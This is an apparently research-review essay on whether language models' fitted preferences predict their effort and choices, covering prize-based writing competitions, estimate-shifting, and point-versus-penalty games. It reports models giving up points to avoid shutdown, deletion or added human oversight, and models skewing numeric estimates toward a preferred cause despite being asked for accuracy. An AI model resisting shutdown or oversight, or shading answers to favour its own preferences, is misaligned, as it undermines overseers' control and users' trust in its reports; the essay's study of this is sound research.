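An agent with well-defined utilities does not necessarily work harder for a better prize. Suppose writing a careful report raises an agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, but the extra effort is as bad for it as losing 4 points. With a prize of 60 points, care gains 6 points on average, so the agent writes a careful report. With a prize of 30 points, care gains only 3, so it writes a careless one. If the agent doesn't mind the extra effort, it writes a careful report for both prizes. Whether or not it minds the effort, it would choose 60 points over 30 if asked.

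The null result is therefore not evidence that the Thurstonian fits were wrong, and Zhou and Ackerman do not claim it is. They conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it in other settings.

One alternative explanation is that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman answer that the texts had room to improve, because the exhortation easily beat the standard prompt and the high-utility prizes did not. But the exhortation may work by changing how the model interprets the request. It made the postmortems 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model could be doing its best at the task as it understands it, with or without a prize, and still write something different when told that the task demands more. In an online discussion of the paper, Ackerman said that a similar exhortation had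 not raised scores on standard benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding, where the models apparently do their best by default.

The models might also ignore prizes that they think are fictional. Zhou and Ackerman point out that harmful causes made the texts worse in the same kind of competition prompt, so the models must have taken some account of what winning would fund. Ackerman added in the discussion that two other language models read the models' reasoning traces and rarely found suspicion in them. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not make the prizes effective either. The effect of the harmful causes is good evidence that the models don't overlook the prize, but weaker evidence that they believe it is real, because a model trained to avoid helping with harm may write a worse text even if it doubts that the sponsor exists.

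The results for harmful causes are also consistent with an agent that has no reason to save effort. Such an agent would do equally good work for any two prizes it wants, and worse work if winning would fund something it opposes. Three of the four domains could not reveal this difference, because nearly all their outcomes are good, even those with negative fitted utilities.

The policy domain contains proposals that a model may oppose, such as compulsory military service. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the high-utility text won 57.3% of the time, the highest rate for any tenth. Ackerman attributes this to the policy domain, where models seemed to do worse work for policies they ranked low rather than better work for those they ranked high. Across all pairs, a larger utility gap did not significantly raise the win rate (odds ratio 1.03 per unit of utility, interval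 0.93 to 1.14). A further experiment could include more outcomes that the models would rather prevent, and check whether they do worse work for those outcomes.

### Cases where preferences do affect behavior

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a promised outcome can change a model's answer. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would send the donation to the good cause, despite the request for accuracy. A model can secure this outcome by changing one number, whereas an essay writer cannot be sure that extra care will win a competition. The two possible recipients were also a good cause and a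 bad one, so the result is consistent with effort that depends only on whether the outcome is good.

An exploratory experiment in the same paper measured persistence. The model had to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted its attempts. In separate prompts, they asked the model to rate a donation to each recipient from 0 to 100. The correlation between rating and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, only Claude's correlation is clearly above zero.

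This is the most direct evidence that models put more effort into outcomes they prefer, and it comes from more capable models than those in the writing competition. But the ratings are not fitted utilities, and a model may give up sooner if the recipient seems suspicious, regardless of its preference for the cause. Repeating this with outcomes from a Thurstonian ranking would connect the two experiments.

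Other evidence is mixed. In a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models choose one of two tasks and do it, and a judge rates the effort in the result. When a reader cited this paper as evidence that preferences drive behavior, Ackerman replied that his own experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the reward. A model that says it likes a task may just be predicting that it will do the task well.

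### Raising a penalty until the model switches

The invented agent's indifference point comes from varying an offer, and a few researchers have similarly varied penalties. In a 2024 experiment by Keeling and colleagues, models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but came with a stated level of pain. In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. The researchers looked for a level of pain or pleasure at which most answers switched away from 3. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) uses the same game to trace how one model makes the decision internally.

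In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with consequences that might matter to an AI system, such as less computing capacity, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, and replaced pleasure with free time. Each consequence had a level from 0 (none) to 10, and each of eight models answered 50 times at every level. They fitted a logit curve to the share of answers choosing 3 and computed the switching point the same way as the invented agent's indifference point.

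The slope was statistically significant in 23 of the 48 fits. Sixteen of those have a switching point between 0 and 10 in the published table, although the text says 15. The coefficients also give the fitted share choosing 3 at each end of the scale:

| Model and consequence | Switching point | Share at level 0 | Share at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, restricted capabilities | 5.2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
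| GPT-5, shutdown | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, shutdown | −5.6 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In this table, only Gemini's switching point lies within the tested range. GPT-5 still takes the points in about two thirds of answers at the highest level, so its switching point of 12.3 is an extrapolation. GPT-4o gives up the extra point in about 90% of answers even at level 0, where there is no threat of shutdown. It seems to react to the mention of shutdown and hardly to the level of threat.

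When the penalty was deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 switched completely between levels 0 and 1, so its switching point of 0.5 is just the midpoint between them. Mikaelson and colleagues classed only 5 of the 48 cases as meaningful trade-offs, partly because many models' choices rose and fell irregularly as the level increased. A logit fitted to such choices still gives a switching point, but the model may not be indifferent at that level.

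The prompt also tells the model that its goal is to maximize points. A model that chooses 3 may just be following this instruction, and the switching point may show how severe a penalty must be before the model stops following it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) has a similar problem, since it set coin rewards against letters that models might like or dislike reading. The paper concedes that in some runs the models may have chosen only between a high and a low coin reward, but notes that pure coin-seeking would have produced the same maximizing behavior in every model and condition.

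Some of the avoidance might also be explained by points, since a model can't earn more after it is shut down. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by announcing that the round was the last. The results did not fit a purely strategic explanation, but the test had only 10 answers per level.

Neither game measures how many points a model would give up to avoid a given penalty. Choosing 3 over 2 always earns one extra point, so the games only find the penalty that offsets one point, on a scale whose steps may be unequal. Holding the penalty fixed and offering 3, 30 or 300 points would measure the trade-off in points, as long as the prompt did not make points the goal.

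### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the consequence real by requiring 20 models to do the task they chose. In one experiment, a model could work on n or 2n items of the same kind. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For each model and task, the researchers fitted

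P(shorter) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·log₂T))),

where T is the average number of tokens needed for the shorter version.

The model would be equally likely to pick either version at T = 2^(−a/b). Wang and colleagues instead report the area under the curve, which is the average probability of picking the shorter version over a range of lengths. This measure still works when a model prefers the shorter version at every length, so the curve never crosses one half. They also add a few artificial answers at both ends to keep the slope finite, which pulls the most decisive curves towards an even split.

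At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers cannot explain this. A model might still prefer short sorting tasks because errors are more likely in long ones, without finding the work tedious.

These choices are better evidence than hypothetical ones because the model has to do the task it chooses. But it writes its choice on the first line, before starting the task, so the curve describes only its choices and doesn't show whether it works harder on the tasks it prefers.

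### From questionnaires to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared predictions from models fitted to 15 established tests of preferences, such as concern for others or dislike of inequality, with predictions from models fitted to choices in games. The three games, including one about a shared resource, put a player's own interest in conflict with the group's. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but models fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

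A model of a repeated game needs more than utility and noise, because a player may cooperate out of concern for the other player or because it expects a favor in return. Abels and colleagues therefore calculate the value of each action from its expected consequences over the remaining rounds. Along with the player's preferences, they estimate how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how reliably it picks the best action, and how often it repeats its last move or chooses at random.

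Some of the success across games may come from these habits, since a tendency to repeat moves could carry over even if preferences did not. The games also share a format that the tests lack. Either way, to predict how a model will act, it makes sense to fit the choice model to decisions from a setting close to the one of interest and check it on a second such setting.
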